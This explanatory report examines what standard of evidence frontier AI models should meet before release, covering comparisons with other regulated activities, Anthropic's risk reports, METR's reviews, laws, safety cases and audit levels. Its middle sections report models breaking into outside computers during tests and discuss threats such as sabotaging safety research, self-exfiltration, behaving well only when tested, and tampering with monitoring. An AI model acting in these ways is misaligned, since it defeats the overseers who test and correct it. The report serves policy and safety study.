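| Activity | Worst credible harm | Reversible? | Did those at risk consent? | Can one fault hit everyone at once? | Uses known in advance? | Do opponents exploit it? | Are small trials informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Disputed, up to extinction | Disputed | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
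| Aircraft | Hundreds of deaths | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Mostly |
| Operating systems | Wide disruption, some deaths | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Medicines | Thousands of deaths | Mostly | Mostly | No | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Commercial spaceflight | Dozens of deaths | Yes | Passengers only | No | Yes | Rarely | Mostly |
| Pathogens | Millions of deaths | Partly | Staff only | By spreading | Mostly | Rarely | Partly |
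| Colliders | Extinction, until the reviews ruled it out | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computer security | Wide disruption, some deaths | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |

These scores are judgments, and several are disputable. The aircraft score covers only accidents. An assessor who also counted deliberate attacks would score aircraft higher in two columns, because hijackers used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people in September 2001. The collider score depends on the date of the assessment, because a disaster that looked worth investigating in 1999 no longer looked credible after physicists investigated it.

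The worst harm is the most contested entry for frontier AI. Estimates of the chance of extinction differ so widely that some specialists would write "wide disruption" instead, as for operating systems. The entry is "disputed" because nobody has ruled out extinction the way physicists ruled out strangelets.

Reversibility depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw published weights. Withdrawing a model also would not remove some of the things it had helped make, such as a new virus.

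People who use a chatbot have accepted some risk, though few know how large it is, but other people who could be harmed have not. There is a strong case that one fault can affect everyone, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a trick that defeats one copy usually works on the rest. Competition between several developers reduces this danger only if their models do not share the same weaknesses.

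A frontier AI developer knows its own laboratory well but cannot list all the ways its model will be used. Frontier AI already faces opponents, because criminals misuse models, and this holds even if no model ever becomes an opponent itself. Small trials reveal common mistakes, such as errors in arithmetic or law, but they reveal much less about the worst hazards, and it may be generous to say they reveal those even partly.

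### Why no single class fits

Frontier AI and operating systems have the same entries in the last five columns, but AI may differ in the first two, which are the size of the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Those two features largely explain why Ebola needs a sealed laboratory and a web browser does not. The number of matching columns is therefore a poor guide to whether AI belongs with operating systems, because the features have unequal weight. For example, a toy that could not hurt anyone would need no certificate even if it scored badly on the other six features.

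The disputed entries also hide differences between the things one model does. When a hospital uses it to recommend drug doses, the harm falls on one patient at a time, the use is known and trials are informative, so the rules for medicines fit well. When a company uses it to write software, the main danger is a flaw that attackers find, which is an ordinary computer security problem. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen raises the same worries as the pathogen. An experimental model that can hack and is running inside its developer's network needs containment before anyone considers making it a product. Training a system far more capable than any before it is the step most like a collider's first run, if that system might be impossible to stop.

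*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides a single developer's risks into four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. No single regulated activity is a natural comparison for all four either, because methods for preventing theft, for example, do not prevent addiction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concludes that in some deployment contexts frontier AI meets the basic definition of a safety-critical system, because its failure there could kill people or destroy valuable property.

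Researchers have drawn different lessons from other industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one camp that would apply existing controls to AI with only minor changes, and another that finds aviation's methods useful if developers also monitor their systems after release. They favour a third approach, which matches each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best. The table supports this third approach, since nearly every row matches frontier AI in some respects but none matches it in all.

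### Choosing the class to fit the conclusion

People's choice of comparison often depends on how dangerous they already think AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that a catastrophe is likely, compare AI with electricity. Bourgon, who thinks extinction is likely, compares it with nuclear weapons. Hinton calls the risk of losing control significant but says experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He prefers a comparison with the FDA. These are examples, and nobody seems to have surveyed researchers to see how strong the pattern is.

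The size of the possible harm is a good reason for comparing AI to one class of regulated activity rather than another, but the comparison is not then evidence of the danger. Someone who argues that AI needs a reactor's rules because it is like a reactor has assumed how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute. The same is true of someone who argues that it needs few rules because it is like electricity.

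Comparing activities one feature at a time reduces the disagreement. An optimist and a pessimist can probably agree that copies of a model share faults, that people misuse it and that bystanders did not consent. They can then focus on the first two columns, where they disagree. Narrower comparisons can also help. Kapoor has objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are under central control, have clear physical limits and cause distinct, sudden disasters. Kierans and colleagues answer by comparing AI with civil reactors, where the danger is an accident in a useful technology.

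### Findings that would change the comparison

Frontier AI would resemble medicines more closely if tests and small releases reliably predicted what happened in wide use. Developers could check this by recording their predictions before each release and publishing how often they were right. The gaps that OpenAI found between safety tests and real use are evidence that such predictions are not yet reliable.

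Frontier AI would look more like work with pathogens if experiments showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, or that it enabled untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work. The most useful experiment would compare novices who had the model with novices who had only a search engine. A clear difference would justify handling that model, and untested successors to it, under containment. If repeated experiments found no difference, with skilled testers and the safeguards turned off, the model would look more like ordinary software.

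Evidence that defenders gain more from new models than attackers do would strengthen the comparison with computer security, where people tolerate many failures because they can repair them. Researchers would need to measure this in hospitals and small public agencies as well as large technology companies.

If engineers could reliably read a model's goals from its weights, AI would be more like aircraft, because they could examine the component they were certifying. This would also answer much of Shlegeris's objection. AI would be less like aircraft if a model were found to have deliberately behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, because trials would then be uninformative about the most serious hazards. Developers would be in the same position as collider physicists, but without the natural evidence of safety that cosmic rays provided.

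## What evidence do developers and governments ask for today?

No American or European authority has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Developers decide how much evidence is enough, though in 2026 outsiders began to examine that evidence closely and governments began to ask for more of it. Anthropic is the most useful case because it publishes long reports on the dangers of its models and has let an outside group criticise the reports.

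### What Anthropic publishes, and who checks it

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes how the company will respond when a model reaches one. With each new model, the company publishes a system card, which reports tests of the model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report on all its models. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers Model 2, an unreleased model that staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). By covering an unreleased model, the report goes further than a product certificate would.

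The main outside checker is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In June 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that the tests could not put an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

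For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could edit the summary, which METR then approved for the system card. This was a quick review, with much less independent checking than flight controls need.

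METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

The August report rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". It defines a misaligned model as one whose processing includes something that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. This definition excludes honest mistakes. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and copying itself to outside computers.

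Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind,

expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims in its contents list. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving visible signs. Widespread unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and if it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The last two claims are that the list of dangers is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately corrupting a model is low.

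Much depends on what the words mean. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" as 60%. The chance that a model has widespread hidden misalignment that safeguards would fail to contain is then

0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250

Another reader, who takes the phrases to mean 1 in 10,000 and 90%, gets 1 in 100,000. By the first reader's numbers, the model could be safe enough only because it was too weak to do catastrophic harm.

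In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one. He accepts most of them for current models but thinks the supporting arguments are often weak. He argues that if widespread misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models would be so wrong that its safeguards would deserve little trust. The model's confidence that nobody is testing it might also trigger hidden misalignment. And when a company deals with eight dangers it thought of, that shows little about the ones it missed. Aviation's method has also failed on dangers that were missed.

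The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims fail.

Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the rating because of recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were taking hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

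Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident among them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for outside review therefore exposed a gap in the company's first search. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed since January, which is also evidence against relying heavily on the company's monitoring.

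### METR's verdict

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of the claim. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

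A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities can be sound. A model that cannot carry out a plan in secret will not do so, whatever its goals are. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and developers are trying to improve them as fast as they can, so Anthropic has to make its case again for each more capable model.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do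 the research.

A certifying authority could not approve an aircraft on a verdict that the manufacturer's conclusion was true but inadequately supported. It has to judge the case the manufacturer submitted, and it would send that case back for more work. METR's reviewers could only publish their opinion. They did so two months after the report appeared and three months after the date it covered, when the models were already in use.

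### Evaluators inside the company

METR based the October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The terms have since changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, with company computers and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

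A developer can still remove confidential details from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say when they depended on information the public could not see.

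Greater access led to a sharper disagreement. In its August report, Anthropic set its threshold for concern about automated research at twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up, and judged that its models had not reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

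This could still be serious oversight despite the redactions. Aircraft makers show regulators trade secrets that passengers never see. But the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas METR can't stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first promised this access in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

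The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer because METR lacks the legal power of a bank supervisor. The criticism of its independence is less consistent with what METR has written, since its reviewers have twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework also specified what would happen if the evidence fell short. The company promised to pause training or deployment if a model became dangerous before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3 of the policy dropped that unilateral promise and kept a narrower one, to delay if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and its leaders considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

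Anthropic's stated reason was that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. It now publishes separate lists of what it will do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of criticisms of the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. In reply, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. In November, a statement organised by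 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the dropped commitment when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Almost any developer could use Anthropic's reasoning, just as almost any could use the earlier argument that a careful company should not stop alone. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they do so too readily, especially when a model is about to break one. In his view, a commitment is worth little if the company rewrites it whenever keeping it seems unwise.

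Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who would no longer be breaking a published rule if they continued.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind call enough

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require evidence from their own staff before release, and neither gives a number for how much is enough. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model could create new ways to cause such harm or make existing ones easier, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee oversees them.

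Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company estimates the risk before any safeguards, applies safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and then decides whether to accept it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the aim as making sure "that residual risk remains at acceptable levels". An internal body must find the safety case adequate before release.

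OpenAI's wording emphasizes how much the safeguards reduce the danger, while Google DeepMind's emphasizes how much danger remains, which is closer to how safety regulators think. In practice, under both frameworks, the people who define "sufficiently" or "acceptable" and judge the evidence also benefit from the release. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

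METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they typically set capability thresholds that trigger security measures for the model's weights and limits on its use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and companies generally set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. The scores are low partly because the criteria are based on the assumption that AI companies should resemble those industries. The lack of a numerical limit matters even if that assumption is wrong, because without one nobody can tell whether a safety case has succeeded.

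### The law in Europe, California and China

The EU's AI Act imposes the most developed legal duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

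A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sends the European Commission a report on each model, normally before release. The developer must also have outside experts evaluate the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find anyone qualified.

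The Act therefore requires evidence and gives an official body the right to see it, but the developer still proposes the standard for passing. The Commission does not issue a certificate, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The EU will soon require an outside body's approval for firewalls, but not for frontier models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. Each developer decides what its framework promises, but the law makes those promises enforceable.

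China does set a pass mark. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and register the service before launch. A 2024 technical standard asks for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refusals of at least 95% of the questions that a model should refuse. Most of the prohibited content is political, discriminatory or otherwise illegal, so passing the test provides very little evidence about catastrophic risk. China's rules show that a government can require a measured result before release, but a 5% failure rate would be far too high for anything that could start an epidemic.

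### The White House accord

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed one set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

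The companies will thus have hired their auditors a month before the standards are due. An audit of internal controls also covers less than certification does. It can establish that a company tests its models and guards their weights as promised, but not whether the models are safe enough. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the administration, but no legal penalty.

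### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals from members of Congress would go further. According to the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December, and each would normally need President Trump's signature.

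Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could stop a model but would have no fixed rule for when to do so.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, and developers would probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

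| Measure | What developers must do | Who judges | Standard | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | European Commission | Developers propose their own risk criteria under the code | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents | State authorities | Mostly the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
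| White House accord | Form safety teams, hire auditors | Outside auditors | Minimum standards for controls due in January 2027 | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Undergo evaluation | New federal regulator | No binding federal safety standard | Government may block the model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Obtain approval before release | New federal regulator | Official approval | No release |
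| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Admit government evaluators | New federal regulator | Possible limits on growth in capabilities | Government may block the model; liability for harm |

### Amodei's outline and its critics

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail. He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

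In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Under such a law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

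The outline would require every frontier developer to adopt several practices that Anthropic follows voluntarily. The waiting period would be justified only if evaluators learned something from it. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he does not say how small they must be before a developer may proceed.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposes licensing, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

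The outline proposes government power over all frontier developers, including Anthropic, which weakens Sacks's objection. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, is better evidence for his suspicion. Calvin said the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

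## What would a proportionate standard of evidence look like?

Current laws and company policies mostly sort models by how much computing went into training them or by what they can do in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby advise grading the decision as well as the system. An assessor would ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover afterwards. Those questions are a good starting point for a proportionate standard, which would require more evidence as the size, spread and irreversibility of the potential harm increase.

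### Grading the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby offer no formula, but a rough one captures the idea:

harm from a wrong decision = (harm per day × days until someone stops it) + harm that continues afterwards

Suppose a new model gives one user in a million dangerous medical advice each day. If the developer releases it to 100 million people and takes ten days to notice, 1,000 people receive the advice. If the developer starts with a million users, the problem is harder to spot and may take 30 days to notice, but only 30 people receive the advice. The smaller release can reasonably go ahead on weaker evidence, even though the model is the same.

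Sometimes most of the harm comes after the decision has been reversed. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but technicians spent days repairing computers by hand. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot stop the harm, so the number of days in the formula has no upper limit.

Developers can therefore qualify for a lower grade by making a decision easier to reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to do this in critical systems. Besides trying to prevent errors, engineers build systems that correct an error before it does harm, enter a safe state if they cannot correct it, and recover after a loss. An AI developer could, for example, keep the previous model running so that it can switch customers back within minutes.

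### Why more of the same testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that everyday methods do not scale up to higher stakes, so running a thousand times as many tests is not enough when the stakes are a thousand times higher. They think the usual evaluations of AI, such as random testing and red-teaming (hiring people to make the model misbehave), provide very low confidence. They also object that developers usually respond to a problem by adjusting the model itself, which the two compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

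Part of the difficulty is that testers don't directly measure what people want to know. For example, testers may find that 1,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards failed, but people want to know whether real attackers will fail too. Inferring that requires a well-supported theory of how the testers' attempts compare with those of real attackers. Running another 9,000 attempts of the same kind wouldn't supply that theory.

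For the most serious hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments that rule out the harm by design. A nuclear power station cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That argument is much more convincing than a calculation showing that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into the necessary arrangement. Similarly, a model with no connection to the internet cannot copy itself there, however it behaves. Someone still has to check that the connection is missing. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be offline.

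A proportionate standard should require different kinds of evidence as the stakes rise. Testing and monitoring may be enough for a decision that a developer can easily reverse, but an irreversible decision needs physical or technical limits on what the model can do, and outsiders who check that those limits hold.

### Safety cases with an adjustable bar

The safety case is a convenient format for this because the same structure can be used for a modest standard or a very strict one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope (the system and conditions of use covered), the objective (what counts as safe enough), the arguments that the system meets the objective, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

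A regulator can make the standard stricter or looser by changing the safety objective. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That probability is 2,000 times lower than the British guideline of 1 in 5,000 per year for an industrial accident that kills 50, and a developer would need 30 million years without such an event to demonstrate it from the operating record alone. An objective can also be comparative, as when makers of self-driving cars argue, as they commonly do, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

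The scope matters as much as the objective. A developer can exclude medical diagnosis from its case, but may then have to explain how it will prevent doctors from using the model that way. It can also give the case an expiry condition. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

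*Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI, sorts arguments that a model is safe into four types. An inability argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that the developer already has reason to trust. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rest on inability, because methods for supporting the others are immature. By the time developers need the other arguments, models will be more dangerous. METR also relied mainly on inability when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

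Companies have begun to use safety cases, though mostly for their own internal review. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would keep updating its safety cases after a model's release. That September, it extended its internal reviews of these cases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the policy, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to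 make them as rigorous as aviation's.

### The York critique

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the industries where safety cases developed, engineers start the case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions for years, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases consist mostly of an argument, made at release, that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it.

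Their example of the fuller approach concerns knowledge of biological and other weapons. The developer notes that the model gets this knowledge from training data that are too large to clean completely. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, records that this training is imperfect, and adds another safeguard. Some risk remains, and a named person or body must accept it or pay for further work. If the developer waits until release to consider the problem, it can no longer change the data cheaply.

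Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that a case written at the end may become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company has already decided to do. They also think splitting the argument into separate cases for each stage of training, as some AI researchers propose, could hide problems that arise between stages.

The criticism applies to much of the literature, but less to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the argument during training and to track after release whether its assumptions still hold. OpenAI's proposal also concerns training. But a safety case that covers a system's whole life is harder to write for AI than for an airliner, because engineers decide what an airliner will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training. A developer would have to revise its list of hazards during training and be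 willing to stop if a new one appeared.

Britain's rule that companies must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable is also hard to apply when extinction is possible. The rule lets a company stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The York researchers note that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite. They hope the rule can resolve this, but no effort to reduce the chance of an infinite loss would be grossly disproportionate, so someone would still have to decide how large a chance of extinction is tolerable.

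### Motivated reasoning and the plain risk report

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that strong safety cases will arrive in time. He also thinks that asking for weak ones could do damage. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, he argues that a researcher who has to write a case for safety will start looking for reasons to call the model safe. The pressure is worse if the company would release the model anyway, since the document then serves mainly to make the company look good.

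He would have companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report gathers the important evidence on both sides, including safety incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. It need not conclude how large the risk is. Experts with no financial ties to the company would check the report, ask for more information, and state publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

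Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case was always meant to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's complaint about the format more than his complaint about incentives, because a company can follow a careful format and still be unwilling to hear bad news.

Bloomfield and Rushby try to counter the bias by asking the safety case's writers to record "defeaters", which are specific doubts about any step in the argument. Before the case is complete, the writers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Someone else can write a counter-case arguing that the system is dangerous. *Safety Cases* proposed something similar for AI, but the York researchers point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered "risk cases" of this kind and rejected them.

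Risk reports have weaknesses too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies the three-to-six-month timetable for Anthropic's reports as the obvious concern. A company could train a much stronger model and begin using it between two reports. An inconclusive report also gives nobody a definite reason to refuse permission.

Risk reports and safety cases suit different decisions. A regular risk report may be enough for a model that the company can withdraw, because regulators mainly need to learn what is happening. Before an irreversible step, someone has to decide yes or no, and the developer should have to defend a definite claim in a safety case. A regulator could require the risk report as part of the safety case. Greenblatt accepts the reverse arrangement, in which developers may include a safety case in the risk report so that outsiders can criticise it.

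### Four levels of audit

Outside auditors can check either document, but their conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far to trust an auditor's findings. They also estimate the costs, but call those estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could miss | Cost |
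|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an online connection, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents; a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, full safety cases, staff in several departments; months | Carelessness; test results chosen to look good; policies that staff ignore | Problems in records they did not sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
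| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything; years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and surprise visits; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

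Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. METR's new arrangement at Anthropic offers some of AAL-3's continuous access, but AAL-3 auditors would also have authority to examine anything and would send unredacted reports to an oversight body.

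Like the old Common Criteria grades, these levels measure how thoroughly a product was examined rather than how safe it is. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad. The levels therefore cannot replace a limit on risk, but a regulator can use them to judge how much to trust a finding that a company has stayed within one.

Even a good audit goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, adds that outsiders cannot currently confirm that they are using the model an auditor tested. For some software, anyone can check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of each component. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would check that the company is running the model they examined, and each audit would lapse under specified conditions.

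### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof can determine whether a developer may proceed. Suppose testers have found no clear sign of danger, but the developer cannot show that its model is safe either. The developer has to wait if it must prove safety, but may proceed if its critics must prove danger. Greenblatt raises this as an objection to his own proposal for risk reports, since companies can hide unfavourable evidence or choose not to look for it. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly lead them to write bad ones.

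The right burden depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that a step is dangerous, H the cost of wrongly allowing it, and B the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing the step has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. It is better to allow the step only if

p < B ÷ (B + H)

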